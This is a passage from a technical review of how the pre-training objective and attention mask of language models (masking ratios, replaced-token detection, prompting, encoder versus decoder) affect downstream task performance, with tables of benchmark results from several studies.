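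Matching the pre-training text to the task mattered about as much as matching the objective. When Zhang and colleagues pre-trained on news instead of general web pages, the score on the news dataset XSum rose from 16.58 to 18.47, while the score on WikiHow fell from 15.64 to 14.67.

PEGASUS also tested adding masked language modeling (MLM) to sentence generation. MLM helped after 100,000 to 200,000 training steps, but at 500,000 steps it held the model back, so the final version left it out. A comparison that ended at 200,000 steps would have favored keeping MLM.

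### Masking ratios in fully trained encoders

The masking ratio is convenient for studying the training objective because experimenters can vary it without changing the architecture, text or type of prediction. Earlier studies, including the one by Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, found that ratios above BERT's 15% work better, especially in larger models. In October 2026, Park and colleagues argued that these studies had confused learning speed with final quality. A higher ratio speeds up learning by giving the model more predictions per text, and training budgets of 10 to 100 billion tokens end before models trained with lower ratios have caught up.

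To find out how much pre-training is enough, they first trained encoders with 150 million and 1.3 billion weights on 8.8 trillion tokens at a 30% masking ratio, then fine-tuned checkpoints saved along the way. Scores on GLUE and SQuAD 2.0 levelled off at around 1 to 2 trillion tokens. BEIR scores showed no significant improvement after the first checkpoint, at 275 billion tokens. The pre-training loss kept falling on both the training text and held-out text. After the plateau, a model can therefore keep improving at filling in masked words without improving at the tasks it is fine-tuned for.

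This is hard to explain if transfer depends simply on similarity, because improvement on a related objective should then carry over. The team fine-tuned successive checkpoints of their 1.3-billion-parameter encoder and of SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter decoder, on multiple-choice questions. The encoder's accuracy levelled off at later checkpoints, while the decoder's kept rising.

For the main comparison, Park and colleagues trained models of three sizes at each ratio, using enough tokens to reach that ratio's plateau: 5 trillion at 3% and 6%, 2 trillion at 15%, and 1 trillion at 30% and 50%.

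| Model size | Masking ratio | GLUE | BEIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 6% | 89.5 | 43.5 |
| 150 million | 15% | 88.9 | 43.8 |
| 150 million | 30% | 88.3 | 44.2 |
| 150 million | 50% | 87.5 | 45.0 |
| 380 million | 15% | 90.2 | 46.0 |
| 380 million | 50% | 89.6 | 47.2 |
| 1.3 billion | 15% | 91.8 | 47.4 |
| 1.3 billion | 50% | 90.7 | 48.3 |

At every model size, a higher masking ratio hurts classification and helps retrieval. The effects are modest. In the smallest model, raising the ratio from 6% to 50% lowers the GLUE score by 2.0 points and raises the BEIR score by 1.5. By comparison, going from the smallest to the largest model at a 15% ratio raises GLUE by 2.9 points and BEIR by 3.6.

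Input similarity can explain the classification result, because fine-tuning uses complete texts, and a text with 6% of its tokens hidden is much closer to complete than one with half of them hidden. It cannot also explain the retrieval result, because retrieval uses complete texts too but works better with the 50% ratio. Something else about the high ratio must help retrieval.

Park and colleagues looked for it in the text vectors, using effective rank, a measure of how many dimensions a set of vectors really uses. One takes the singular values $\sigma_k$ of the matrix of vectors (the amount of spread along each of its main directions), divides them by their sum to get shares $q_k$, and computes

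$$\mathrm{erank} = \exp\left(-\sum_k q_k \log q_k\right).$$

If the spread of the vectors is divided equally among four directions, the effective rank is 4. If the shares are 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, it is about 1.2, since nearly all the spread lies along one direction. Effective rank tended to rise with the masking ratio, possibly because predicting many missing words at once forces the model to keep more kinds of information in its vectors.

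One experiment tested whether effective rank was the cause by training a model at 6% masking with an added penalty that spreads the vectors apart. BEIR scores improved, but by less than with 50% masking, and GLUE scores fell. Higher rank may partly explain why high masking ratios help retrieval, but raising it directly did not reproduce the full benefit.

### One model with two output heads

If classification and retrieval benefit from different objectives, a single model might learn both. Park and colleagues tried several mixing ratios in the smallest model.

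| Masking during pre-training | GLUE | BEIR |
|---|---|---|
| Falling from 50% to 6% | 88.8 | 43.9 |
| Random, between 5% and 50% | 88.0 | 44.2 |
| Either 5% or 50%, shared head | 88.9 | 44.7 |
| Either 5% or 50%, separate heads | 89.4 | 45.1 |

Masking at random ratios gave about the same scores as masking at a constant 30%. Mixing ratios of 5% and 50% did better. The mix had four texts masked at 5% for every one masked at 50%, because the model learns more slowly at the lower ratio. With a separate output head for each ratio, the model came within 0.1 of the single-ratio models' best scores on GLUE (89.5) and BEIR (45.0).

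The idea for separate heads came from comparing models trained at ratios of 6% and 50%. Their input embeddings were almost identical, but their output heads had clearly different shapes. Neither classification nor search keeps the pre-training head, so the head can only affect the result through the gradients it passes back to the rest of the model during pre-training. Park and colleagues conjecture that the gradients of the two ratios interfere when they share a head. They did not measure this interference, but the improvement from separating the heads is consistent with it.

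The finished UltraBERT models combine this with distillation, which trains a small model to reproduce a larger one's predicted probabilities. Distillation from the largest encoder raised the 380-million-weight model's GLUE score from 90.2 to 90.8 at 15% masking, but lowered its BEIR score from 47.2 to 46.5 at 50% masking, so the team applied it only to texts masked at 5%. The final 380-million-weight model scored 91.0 on GLUE and 47.7 on BEIR, the best results in their comparison among encoders of up to 500 million weights. The 150-million-weight model scored 89.5 and 45.2, barely above the results already achieved with separate heads.

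### Detecting replaced words

Replaced-token detection also brings pre-training closer to the task, by avoiding the mask placeholder that BERT's developers saw as a mismatch with fine-tuning. A small generator model fills the hidden positions with plausible words, and the main model labels every token as original or replaced. Models trained this way usually beat MLM models on classification, and researchers have often attributed this to faster learning.

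Park and colleagues compared MLM and replaced-token detection after both had plateaued. They adjusted the generator so that the share of words it actually changed matched the share hidden in MLM, and averaged scores on GLUE (without one task, discussed below) and SQuAD 2.0. Replaced-token detection still did better, so its advantage was not only speed. The gap was largest when around 15% of words were replaced or hidden, and shrank towards 3% and 50%. They suggest that at 50% the generator has too little context to make convincing substitutions, and at 3% so few words change that how they change hardly matters. On this evidence, a classification model can reduce the mismatch between pre-training and fine-tuning by using realistic substitutions or by hiding very few words.

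The omitted task, the CoLA grammaticality test, gives the clearest example in these experiments of a match between objective and task. Continuing to train the smallest encoder, pre-trained at 50% masking, with replaced-token detection for just 100 billion tokens raised its CoLA score from 61.6 to 71.5. Its average on the other GLUE tasks rose from 91.2 to 91.7.

Spotting a word that does not belong in its sentence is nearly the same judgement as spotting an unacceptable sentence, which is the CoLA task. The comparison is also well controlled, since it shows one model before and after a short change of objective. The average over all eight GLUE tasks would rise by about 1.7 points, and CoLA alone would supply three quarters of the increase. A higher GLUE average can therefore come mostly from one task that closely matches the training objective.

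Alajrami and Aletras (2022), in *How does the pre-training objective affect what large language models learn*, found a weaker version of the same thing. One of their objectives was to detect words that had been shuffled or randomly replaced. In a BERT-sized model, it tied with MLM on average GLUE score, at 79.8, but was 3.0 points better on CoLA and 2.1 points worse on sentiment. In their smallest model, MLM did better on CoLA.

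Detection objectives seem to produce poor text embeddings for retrieval. DeBERTaV3, an encoder trained with replaced-token detection, averaged 74.2 on Park and colleagues' classification benchmarks but only 20.7 on retrieval. The smaller UltraBERT scored 75.4 on classification and 45.3 on retrieval. The two models also differ in architecture and training text, so the objective may not explain the whole gap.

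### Objectives that have little to do with meaning

If close matches help, an objective with no apparent connection to any language task should transfer badly. Alajrami and Aletras tested this by keeping BERT's architecture and 15% masking but changing what the model predicted about each hidden token. One version predicted only the first character, so "cat" and "computer" had the same answer. Another predicted the remainder when the sum of the token's character codes is divided by five, which is 2 for "cat" (99 + 97 + 116 = 312). A third predicted a randomly assigned label from 0 to 4.

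| Objective | GLUE, 12 layers | GLUE, 8 layers | GLUE, 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden token (MLM) | 79.8 | 76.4 | 74.7 |
| First character | 76.7 | 75.0 | 72.6 |
| Character-code remainder | 75.2 | 72.9 | 70.4 |
| Random label | 56.4 | 69.3 | 68.1 |

A model trained to predict character-code remainders scored only 4 to 5 points lower than one trained with MLM. Simple classifiers trained on the models' hidden states gave similar results. In identifying whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural, the remainder model scored 89.1 and the MLM model 87.4. Alajrami and Aletras concluded that the training text and model size may matter more than the objective.

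The results do not fully support that conclusion. Fine-tuning on hundreds of thousands of labelled examples teaches a model a lot by itself, so the 4-layer model scored 68.1 on GLUE even after pre-training on random labels. Relative to that baseline, the remainder objective gave only about a third of the benefit of MLM (2.3 points out of 6.6). In the 12-layer model it gave four fifths, but that model did so badly after random-label pre-training, scoring 23.3 on sentence similarity, that this pre-training may have harmed it.

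The other reason is that these objectives are closer to MLM than they look. Let $g(v)$ be the class of a token $v$, such as its first character or its remainder. The probability that a hidden token belongs to class $c$, given the visible text $x_{\mathcal{M}}$, is

$$P(c \mid x_{\mathcal{M}}) = \sum_{v:\, g(v) = c} P(v \mid x_{\mathcal{M}}).$$

The best possible prediction of the remainder depends on how likely each word is in that context, so a model can do well at this task only by learning much of what MLM teaches. The tasks differ in how much information each answer gives the model. One of five classes carries at most 2.3 bits, one of 29 first-character classes at most 4.9, and one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 up to 15.6.

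Yamaguchi, Ozaki and colleagues (2023), in *How does the task complexity of masked pretraining objectives affect downstream performance?*, tested this idea by having models predict the first or last $n$ characters of each hidden token. A larger $n$ gives more classes to predict and an objective closer to MLM. They pre-trained 14 such models and one MLM model, all the size of BERT-base, and fine-tuned each five times per task.

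| Objective | GLUE | SQuAD 1.1 | English parsing |
|---|---|---|---|
| First character, 29 classes | 78.2 | 85.6 | 87.8 |
| First 2 characters | 78.4 | 86.8 | 87.8 |
| First 4 characters | 79.0 | 87.9 | 88.8 |
| First 9 characters | 78.9 | 87.4 | 88.5 |
| Last 9 characters | 79.1 | 88.4 | 88.7 |
| Hidden token (MLM) | 80.8 | 88.1 | 88.8 |

Scores mostly rose with the number of classes, most clearly on tasks with plenty of training data. Predicting four characters, or roughly 20,000 classes, was about enough to match MLM on question answering and parsing. On SQuAD, the simpler objectives mainly made the model choose a completely wrong part of the passage more often. The last-character model did so in 9.1% of cases, compared with 6.6% for MLM. When the models found roughly the right place, they were about equally accurate.

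On GLUE, however, even the nine-character models stayed nearly 2 points below MLM. About three quarters of the gap for the first-nine-character model came from CoLA and RTE, which have fewer than 9,000 training examples each. Yamaguchi and colleagues pre-trained each model only once, so some of this could be chance variation between pre-training runs. But the overall pattern agrees with the earlier results, in that the exact objective matters most when the downstream task has few labelled examples to make up for a poor match.

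### Rewriting the task as a blank to fill

Prompt-based fine-tuning leaves pre-training unchanged and turns a downstream classification task into the kind of fill-in-the-blank question that the model learned to answer in pre-training. For example, a model should label the film review "The plot drags and the jokes fall flat" as unfavourable. A template, called the pattern, adds "It was ___." to the review. A rule called the verbaliser assigns one word to each label, such as "great" to favourable and "terrible" to unfavourable.

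The model then scores words for the blank with its original language-modelling head. If $s_w$ is the score of word $w$ and $v(y)$ the word assigned to label $y$, the probability of the label is

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{s_{v(y)}}}{\sum_{y'} e^{s_{v(y')}}}.$$

Suppose the pre-trained model gives "great" a probability of 0.02 and "terrible" 0.06, with the rest spread over other words. Comparing only the two label words gives 0.25 and 0.75, so the correct label, "terrible", already has the higher probability, and the loss is 0.29. An ordinary new classification head starts with random weights, so its probabilities are near 0.5 and its loss is near 0.69. The prompted model therefore starts fine-tuning closer to the correct prediction.

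This is a much cleaner test of similarity than comparing ELMo with BERT, because both versions start from the same pre-trained weights and learn from the same labelled examples. One version uses the pre-training task itself, so the experimenter also knows which is closer to pre-training before seeing any scores.

Schick and Schütze popularised the approach with a method called PET, which they found especially useful when labelled data was scarce. However, their best results cannot show how much the match contributed. Le Scao and Rush (2021) point out in *How Many Data Points is a Prompt Worth?* that PET also labels extra examples automatically, combines models trained with different prompts, and distils the combination into an ordinary classifier.

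LM-BFF, which Gao and colleagues described in *Making Pre-trained Language Models Better Few-shot Learners* (2020), searches for prompts automatically and adds a few worked examples to each input. With only a few training examples, it beat ordinary fine-tuning by 11% on average and by up to 30%. *Revisiting Self-Training for Few-Shot Learning of Language Model* (2021) describes LM-BFF's results as comparable to those of models fine-tuned on the full labelled datasets. But the worked examples give the model information that ordinary fine-tuning does not put in the input, which could account for some of the gain.

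### What a prompt is worth

Le Scao and Rush removed these extras. They fine-tuned the large RoBERTa model, which has 355 million weights, with either a new classification head or a hand-written prompt. They tested both methods on MNLI and seven tasks from SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE, using training sets that ranged from 10 examples to the full dataset. They repeated every experiment four times, for a total of 1,892 training runs.

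They then measured the benefit of prompting in labelled examples. If the ordinary model needs 1,500 examples to reach 70% accuracy and the prompted model needs 1,000, the prompt is worth 500 examples at that accuracy. The reported advantage is the average over all accuracy levels that both models reached.

They also ran a control that replaced the meaningful label words with random first names. In the film-review example, the model would learn to fill the blank with "Anna" for favourable reviews and "David" for unfavourable ones. This keeps the pattern and the original head but removes any help from the label words' meaning.

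| Task | Prompt over new head | Meaningful words over names | Names over new head |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (inference) | 3,506 ± 536 | 150 ± 252 | 3,355 ± 612 |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 752 ± 46 | 299 ± 81 | 453 ± 90 |
| RTE (inference) | 282 ± 34 | 404 ± 68 | −122 ± 62 |
| CB (inference) | 90 ± 2 | 78 ± 2 | 12 ± 1 |
| WiC (word senses) | −424 ± 74 | −354 ± 166 | −70 ± 160 |

Prompts helped on every task except WiC, in which the model decides whether a word has the same sense in two sentences. Perhaps that question is hard to phrase as a blank that would occur in ordinary text. On the three tasks missing from the table, prompts helped about as much as 280 to 380 extra examples, but the margins of error were very wide on two of them.

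On CB and RTE, nearly all the benefit came from the meaning of the label words. Using names as label words was barely better than using a new head on CB, and worse on RTE. Both datasets are small, so a model has little chance to learn which name stands for which label. On MNLI, names did almost as well as real label words, so the benefit there must come from the added words of the pattern or from reusing the original head and the blank position. This control cannot distinguish between these two explanations. Le Scao and Rush credit the pattern, and observe that with more data a model can adapt to meaningless label words.

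Prompting's accuracy advantage shrinks as training data grows, and the 3,500 examples it is worth on MNLI are less than 1% of the training set. The comparison also slightly favors prompting, because Le Scao and Rush used the best-performing pattern for each task. They found that patterns mostly differed by less than repeated runs of the same pattern did, and choosing the best of several noisy results makes it look better than it is. The advantages on MNLI, BoolQ and RTE are probably too large to come from this selection alone.

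### Learning the format of a test

If a better-matched format can help as much as thousands of extra examples, some gains that look like transferred knowledge may come from the format. In *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Haj Ahmed, Zhang and Grissom (2026) examined this in seven large language models with 4 billion to 671 billion weights. They fine-tuned each model on 4,800 multiple-choice reading questions in six Arabic dialects, then tested it on three other Semitic languages (Hebrew, Amharic and Maltese) and three non-Semitic ones (Japanese, Korean and French).

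If knowledge of Arabic transferred to its relatives, the Semitic languages should have gained more than unrelated ones. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B improved from an average of 45.3% to 78.8%. It gained 44 points on Hebrew and 41 on Maltese but only 22 on Amharic, compared with 33 on French and 32 on Korean. DeepSeek-V3.1, which started at 88.2%, gained 2.3 points, and Qwen3-8B, which started at 75.2%, gained nothing.

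Haj Ahmed and colleagues report no advantage for Semitic languages, although the smaller GPT-OSS-20B gained an average of about 31 points on them and 13 on the others. This model started at 41% on the Semitic languages and 76% on the others, so it had much more room to improve on the first group. Fine-tuning removed an average of 56% of its errors on the Semitic languages and 54% on the others. In a regression across all the models and languages that accounted for the starting score, Semitic languages gained about 8 points less than the rest.

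Haj Ahmed and colleagues then let the models reason in writing before answering, without any fine-tuning. GPT-OSS-120B gained 41.0 points and GPT-OSS-20B gained 22.8, compared with 33.5 and 22.0 from fine-tuning. Since reasoning adds no knowledge of Arabic, the team concluded that the models could already understand the passages and that fine-tuning mostly taught them to answer in the required format, a single digit scored immediately after the question. They call this task-format alignment.

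The reasoning test is limited evidence because the written reasoning often stated the answer before the model was scored. It shows that the models could answer the questions, but not that fine-tuning worked in the same way. Qwen3-8B gained 4.3 points from reasoning and none from fine-tuning, so a model that gains from one does not always gain from the other. The tests were also small and narrow, with 100 multiple-choice reading questions per language. Knowledge of Arabic might help more on a test of Hebrew word forms, where the grammar the two languages share matters directly.

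## Similarity of the attention mask: encoders and decoders trained alike

Most of the experiments so far changed the model's prediction task but kept its attention mask bidirectional. The mask is a stricter constraint than the task, because training cannot let a token attend to a position that the mask blocks.

The pre-training mask, the fine-tuning mask and the task have to fit together. The model learns its weights under the pre-training mask. Engineers can keep that mask for fine-tuning or swap it, since a mask is a fixed rule and changing it leaves every weight in place. Tasks differ in which words must be available at which positions. Predicting the next word requires only the words before it. Settling the sense of "bank" in "The bank eroded slowly" requires a later word, "eroded". Sentiment classification requires the whole text, but only at the position that feeds the output head.

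A causal model can classify text because the hidden state at the last word, "slowly", can draw on all four words, and a classification head can be placed there. But the model computes its state at "bank" without "eroded", and can relate the two words only from "eroded" onwards. The restriction is more serious with a pair of sentences, because words in the second can attend to the first but not the other way round.

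### Crossing the two masks

Artetxe, Du and colleagues (2022), in *On the Role of Bidirectionality in Language Model Pre-Training*, trained 24 models with 125 million to 6.7 billion weights, each on 100 billion tokens. They then fine-tuned every model on six GLUE tasks, once with a causal mask and once with a bidirectional mask. The classification head took its input from a special token at the end of the text, so it had access to every word even under the causal mask.

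MLM normally needs a bidirectional mask, but Artetxe and colleagues also made it work with a causal one by moving the hidden tokens to the end of the text and keeping their original position numbers. With "bank" hidden, the model receives "The", "eroded", "slowly" and then a placeholder numbered as the second position. The placeholder can attend to all three words because they come before it, so the model can use both sides of the gap although no visible word attends forwards.

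The scores are average accuracies over the six tasks.

| Pre-training | 355M, causal fine-tuning | 355M, bidirectional fine-tuning | 6.7B, causal fine-tuning | 6.7B, bidirectional fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal mask, CLM | 85.8 | 77.1 | 88.6 | 80.3 |
| Causal mask, MLM | 85.2 | 85.1 | – | – |
| Causal mask, CLM and MLM mixed | 85.9 | 82.5 | 88.8 | 84.7 |
| Bidirectional mask, MLM | 81.0 | 88.0 | 82.6 | 91.0 |

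Changing the mask between pre-training and fine-tuning lowers the scores of the 6.7-billion-weight models by about 8 points, whichever mask they were pre-trained with. The drop doesn't shrink as models grow. The largest causal model, fine-tuned with a bidirectional mask, scores below the smallest bidirectional model (84.4), which has 54 times fewer weights.

When the pre-training and fine-tuning masks match, the bidirectional models still lead by 2 to 2.5 points at every size above the smallest. At 355 million weights, changing the objective from CLM to MLM under a causal mask lowers the best score from 85.8 to 85.2, and then changing to a bidirectional mask raises it to 88.0. The mask therefore accounts for the whole lead at this size, although the team ran the causal MLM variant only at 125 and 355 million weights.

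The causal MLM model is also the only one that does equally well with either fine-tuning mask, probably because its placeholders kept their old position numbers, which gave it practice in attending to words with later numbers. The mixed model had some of that practice and lost about half as much as the CLM model when the mask changed. If this explanation is right, part of the loss comes from attention the model never learned, and a different pre-training objective can reduce it.

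At 6.7 billion weights, two sentence-pair tasks, MRPC and RTE, account for four fifths of the bidirectional model's average lead. It is ahead by 5.1 points on MRPC and 6.5 on RTE, but by only 0.1 on sentiment and 0.4 on grammaticality. The MRPC and RTE development sets are small, so a single difference of this size could be partly luck, but the bidirectional model led on MRPC at all five model sizes, by 2.7 to 6.2 points. One would expect larger gaps on pair tasks if a causal mask hurts because the first sentence never has access to the second.

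### When causal models do better

Causal models did better when Artetxe and colleagues tested them without fine-tuning. The largest causal model averaged 69.0 on six multiple-choice tests, compared with 67.8 for the mixed model. It was also better at next-token prediction, with a perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better) of 11.4, compared with 12.0 for the mixed model. Increasing model size did not close this gap.

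Artetxe and colleagues tested a bidirectional mask on a task that suits it. The model receives the first 80% of a document and predicts the rest, so it can safely use bidirectional attention within the given part. A 355-million-parameter model trained on this task scored 15.9, while an ordinary causal model did slightly better at 15.7. They attribute this to the number of predictions, because a model trained this way gets no loss from the tokens in the given part. The closer match to the task did not make up for having fewer predictions to learn from.

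A causal model can also use later words indirectly. To fill the gap in "The ___ eroded slowly", it can score the whole sentence with each candidate, such as "bank", in the gap, so the words after the gap affect each score. Choosing among 32 candidates this way, the largest CLM model was right 78.0% of the time and the bidirectional MLM model 78.7%. This requires one run of the model per candidate.

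Wang, Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *What Language Model Architecture and Pretraining Objective Work Best for Zero-Shot Generalization?*, found the same dependence on use in larger models. They compared three designs after 168 billion tokens of pre-training:

- a causal decoder with 4.8 billion weights
- a decoder of the same size with bidirectional attention over its input and causal attention over its output
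- an 11-billion-weight encoder-decoder, which has one stack of layers for the input and another for the output

Immediately after pre-training to predict the next token, the causal decoder scored highest on a broad set of prompted tasks, with 44.2, compared with 43.5 and 39.9 for the other two designs and 32.9 for chance. Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned every design for 13 billion tokens on a mixture of prompted tasks and tested them on other tasks. The order reversed, with the MLM-trained encoder-decoder first and the MLM-trained decoder with bidirectional input close behind on the broader benchmark.

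Removing the causal mask from a CLM model's input only when multitask fine-tuning began made no meaningful difference, whereas the same kind of change lowered scores by 8 points in the GLUE experiments. One obvious difference between the set-ups, among several, is the length of fine-tuning. Thirteen billion tokens give a model far more time to adapt to a new mask than one GLUE dataset does.

### Pairs of models from 17 million to 1 billion weights

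Neither 2022 study trained its models for as long as current models are trained. *Seq vs Seq* (Weller, Ricci and colleagues, 2025) did, using Ettin, a suite that pairs an encoder with a decoder at each of six sizes. The models in each pair share the same architecture, data and training recipe, and differ only in mask and objective. Training ran to about 2 trillion tokens, except for the largest pair, which stopped at about 667 billion for lack of computing time.

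In the table, the search score is nDCG@10 on MS MARCO, a set of real web queries. The generative score is the average over ten tests done without fine-tuning, such as finishing a story or answering trivia questions.

| Weights | MNLI, encoder | MNLI, decoder | Search, encoder | Search, decoder | Generative, encoder | Generative, decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17M | 79.5 | 77.6 | 30.9 | 29.1 | 35.1 | 36.4 |
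| 32M | 83.4 | 80.4 | 35.1 | 32.9 | 36.6 | 38.7 |
| 68M | 87.0 | 83.9 | 38.2 | 36.1 | 39.1 | 41.8 |
| 150M | 89.2 | 85.6 | 40.0 | 37.7 | 42.9 | 46.2 |
| 400M | 91.3 | 88.2 | 42.2 | 39.9 | 48.2 | 53.1 |
| 1B | 91.8 | 89.9 | 43.4 | 41.7 | 50.7 | 59.0 |

At every size, the encoder scores higher on MNLI and search, and the decoder scores higher on the generative average. Weller and colleagues note that the 400-million-weight encoder beats the 1-billion-weight decoder on MNLI, 91.3 to 89.9. That decoder had only a third of the usual training, but the 150-million-weight encoder also beats the fully trained 400-million-weight decoder. For MNLI and search, in models of this size, using the right mask and objective helps roughly as much as doubling the number of weights, or a little more.

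The opposite claim, that a 400-million-weight decoder beats a 1-billion-weight encoder on generative tasks, has weaker support. The decoder does score higher (53.1 to 50.7), but the encoder is also undertrained, and at every smaller size the encoder beats the decoder one step below it. The decoder's lead over an encoder of the same size does grow steadily, from 1.3 points to 8.3.

The encoders also needed a workaround to generate text. The experimenters put three placeholders at the end of the text and repeatedly had the encoder fill in the first one. They acknowledge that this method could be better, partly because encoders are poor at judging when an answer should end. Encoders are better suited to multiple-choice tests. On ARC, a set of school science questions, the encoder beat the decoder at every size up to 400 million weights, but on the trivia test the 400-million-weight encoder scored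 6.4 and the decoder 18.3.

### Which tasks need the words that come later

Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues tested a wider range of fine-tuned tasks. They did more than 15,000 fine-tuning and evaluation runs on 12 datasets, with six learning rates and five random seeds for each combination of model and dataset. Their models have 210 million, 610 million and 1 billion weights and trained on about 100 billion tokens. The scores below are for the largest model.

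| Dataset | MLM | CLM | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 92.9 | 92.5 | 0.4 |
| QQP (duplicate questions) | 87.4 | 83.7 | 3.8 |
| MNLI (inference) | 84.4 | 71.9 | 12.5 |
| Entity labelling, three datasets | 92.5 | 92.5 | 0.1 |
| SQuAD (question answering) | 79.9 | 70.5 | 9.4 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (some questions unanswerable) | 75.0 | 58.0 | 17.0 |
| ReCoRD (filling in a missing entity) | 56.0 | 4.9 | 51.1 |
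| MS MARCO (search) | 91.5 | 90.9 | 0.6 |
| Natural Questions (search) | 87.9 | 88.7 | −0.8 |
| MLDR (search in long documents) | 60.5 | 56.5 | 4.1 |

The attention mask again makes little difference to single-sentence sentiment classification but a large one to sentence-pair tasks. Question answering shows the largest gap, 25.8 points on average, but two thirds of that comes from ReCoRD, on which the CLM model almost completely failed. The 9.4-point gap on SQuAD is a better indication of how much causal pre-training hurts question answering. The gap in search comes from long documents.

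Named entity recognition, which includes labelling the names of people and places, is the exception. CLM and MLM models tie at the smallest and largest sizes. At 610 million weights, the CLM model leads an MLM model trained with 40% masking by 0.5, but an MLM model trained with 20% masking matches it. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues suggest that recognising a name depends less on wide context than the other tasks do. Entity recognition was also one of the two tasks in the 2019 comparison where freezing and fine-tuning gave nearly the same result, so it may be easy for any well-trained model.

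The MNLI gap of 12.5 points here is much larger than the gaps in other experiments. The 1.3-billion-weight causal model of Artetxe and colleagues was 1.8 points behind on MNLI when it kept its causal mask in fine-tuning, and the 1-billion-weight Ettin decoder was 1.9 points behind. All the models in this experiment used a bidirectional mask in fine-tuning, which stopped after at most 1,000 steps of 32 examples. The CLM models therefore had to learn to use a new mask from 32,000 examples or fewer, and this probably explains much of the gap. The entity result is more impressive because the CLM models drew level despite the change of mask.

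### Switching the objective part-way

If a model pre-trained with CLM lacks something a task needs, further training with MLM might help. Two of these teams tested this and reached opposite conclusions. Weller and colleagues found that their decoders still did not match their encoders after continued training, whereas Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues found that CLM followed by MLM beats MLM alone.

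Both continued for about 50 billion tokens. The Ettin paper states this figure, and I calculated the other from 22,000 steps of 2.36 million tokens each, which comes to 52 billion. But the models had done very different amounts of CLM by then. Wang and colleagues ran a third version in 2022, which falls between them.

| Experiment | CLM tokens before the switch | Tokens after the switch | Second stage relative to first | Objective after the switch |
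|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weller and colleagues, 400M | 2,000 billion | 50 billion | 2.5% | MNTP, 15% hidden |
| Wang and colleagues, 4.8B | 168 billion | 51 billion | 30% | MLM on short spans, 15% hidden |
| Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, 610M | 99 billion | 52 billion | 52% | MLM, 40% hidden |

The gap in the number of predictions is even larger. Predicting 15 per cent of 50 billion tokens gives 7.5 billion predictions, after 2 trillion under CLM. Predicting 40 per cent of 52 billion tokens gives about 21 billion, after 99 billion under CLM.

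With the full second stage, the switched 610-million-weight model scored 88.4 on classification, against 87.5 for a model trained with MLM throughout on the same number of tokens. It also did better on entity labelling, equally well on search and a point worse on question answering. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues saved another version after only 2,000 steps of the second stage, or 4.7 billion tokens. That is about 5% of the first stage, the closest they came to the Ettin proportion. This version was still behind MLM training on classification (85.4 to 87.1), search (78.6 to 80.4) and question answering (47.9 to 63.6), which agrees with the Ettin result at a similar proportion.

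In Ettin, models pre-trained on 2 trillion tokens with one objective changed fairly little after 50 billion more with the other. Switching decoders to MLM helped search much more than inference. The 400-million-weight decoder's search score rose from 39.9 to 41.4, two thirds of the way to the encoder's 42.2, and the largest decoder closed over 90% of the gap. On MNLI, the same 400-million-weight decoder fell slightly, from 88.2 to 87.6, while the encoder scored 91.3. Switching encoders to CLM also had limited effects. An encoder trained this way still beat the original decoder on MNLI, 89.4 to 88.2, and was still well behind it on the generative average, 49.1 to 53.1.

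The bridging objective could also contribute. In masked next-token prediction (MNTP), the model predicts a masked token from the hidden state of the position before it. If "eroded" is masked, the model predicts it from the state at "bank", as in CLM, but that state can now include information from "slowly". In plain MLM, the model predicts the token from the placeholder's own position. MNTP therefore requires less change from a decoder, which might make the conversion quicker but shallower. None of the three teams ran both objectives from the same starting model, so the effect of the objective cannot be separated from that of the proportions.

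Weller and colleagues attribute the disagreement to training length, arguing that 100 billion tokens is too few for a fair test. CLM learns faster at first because it makes more predictions per text. The other team's learning curves support this. The CLM model led on classification by 78.6 to 72.5 after 12 billion tokens, but trailed by 82.7 to 85.6 after 47 billion. Park and colleagues found that encoders need 1 to 2 trillion tokens to level off on GLUE, so an MLM model trained on 100 or 150 billion still has much room to improve, and CLM's faster start is an advantage at that scale.

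Seen this way, CLM gives a head start that MLM training eventually makes unnecessary. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues also mixed the two objectives within a single budget of 99 billion tokens. Spending a quarter of the budget on CLM and then switching to MLM beat MLM alone on all four kinds of task, by 0.3 points on search and 5.0 on question answering. Spending half the budget on CLM made question answering worse than with MLM alone. The comparison slightly favors mixing because the MLM-only model uses 40% masking. Against the best MLM-only ratio for each kind of task, the model with a quarter of CLM leads by about 0.3 points on classification, entities and search, and by 2.8 on question answering.

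CLM can help even a model that is already an encoder. In *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining*, Touchent and de la Clergerie (2026) adapted existing French and English encoders to biomedical text. One version trained with MLM throughout. The other switched to a causal mask and CLM, then returned to a bidirectional mask and MLM for a tenth as many tokens as the CLM phase. With the same text and token count, switching to CLM and back raised the average F1 on eight French tasks by 2.8 points in the smaller model and 1.2 in the larger. On 11 English tasks, the gain was 0.3 to 0.8 points.

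The gains were largest for the French encoder, which had the most to learn because it had trained on general web text with no biomedical sources. The English encoder had probably already trained on biomedical papers. Most of the French gain came from classifying documents, many of them long, and very little came from labelling entities.

Touchent and de la Clergerie also froze parts of the smaller French model during the CLM phase to find out where the benefit arises. Freezing the lowest eight of its 22 layers reduced the score from 61.6 to 59.3, statistically indistinguishable from MLM alone, while freezing seven middle layers left it at 61.2. So the CLM phase helps by changing the early layers, and those changes persist after training returns to MLM. Training a model temporarily under a mask that its finished version never uses can therefore improve it, provided that training ends with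 the mask it will use.

### Match against scale

Encoders do better on search in these matched comparisons, but large decoders adapted for the purpose top leaderboards such as MTEB. These decoders have usually had far more pre-training. In *What Makes Decoder-Based Sentence Embeddings Strong?*, Okada, Sugimoto and colleagues (2026) compare the encoders' advantage with the advantage of extra pre-training.

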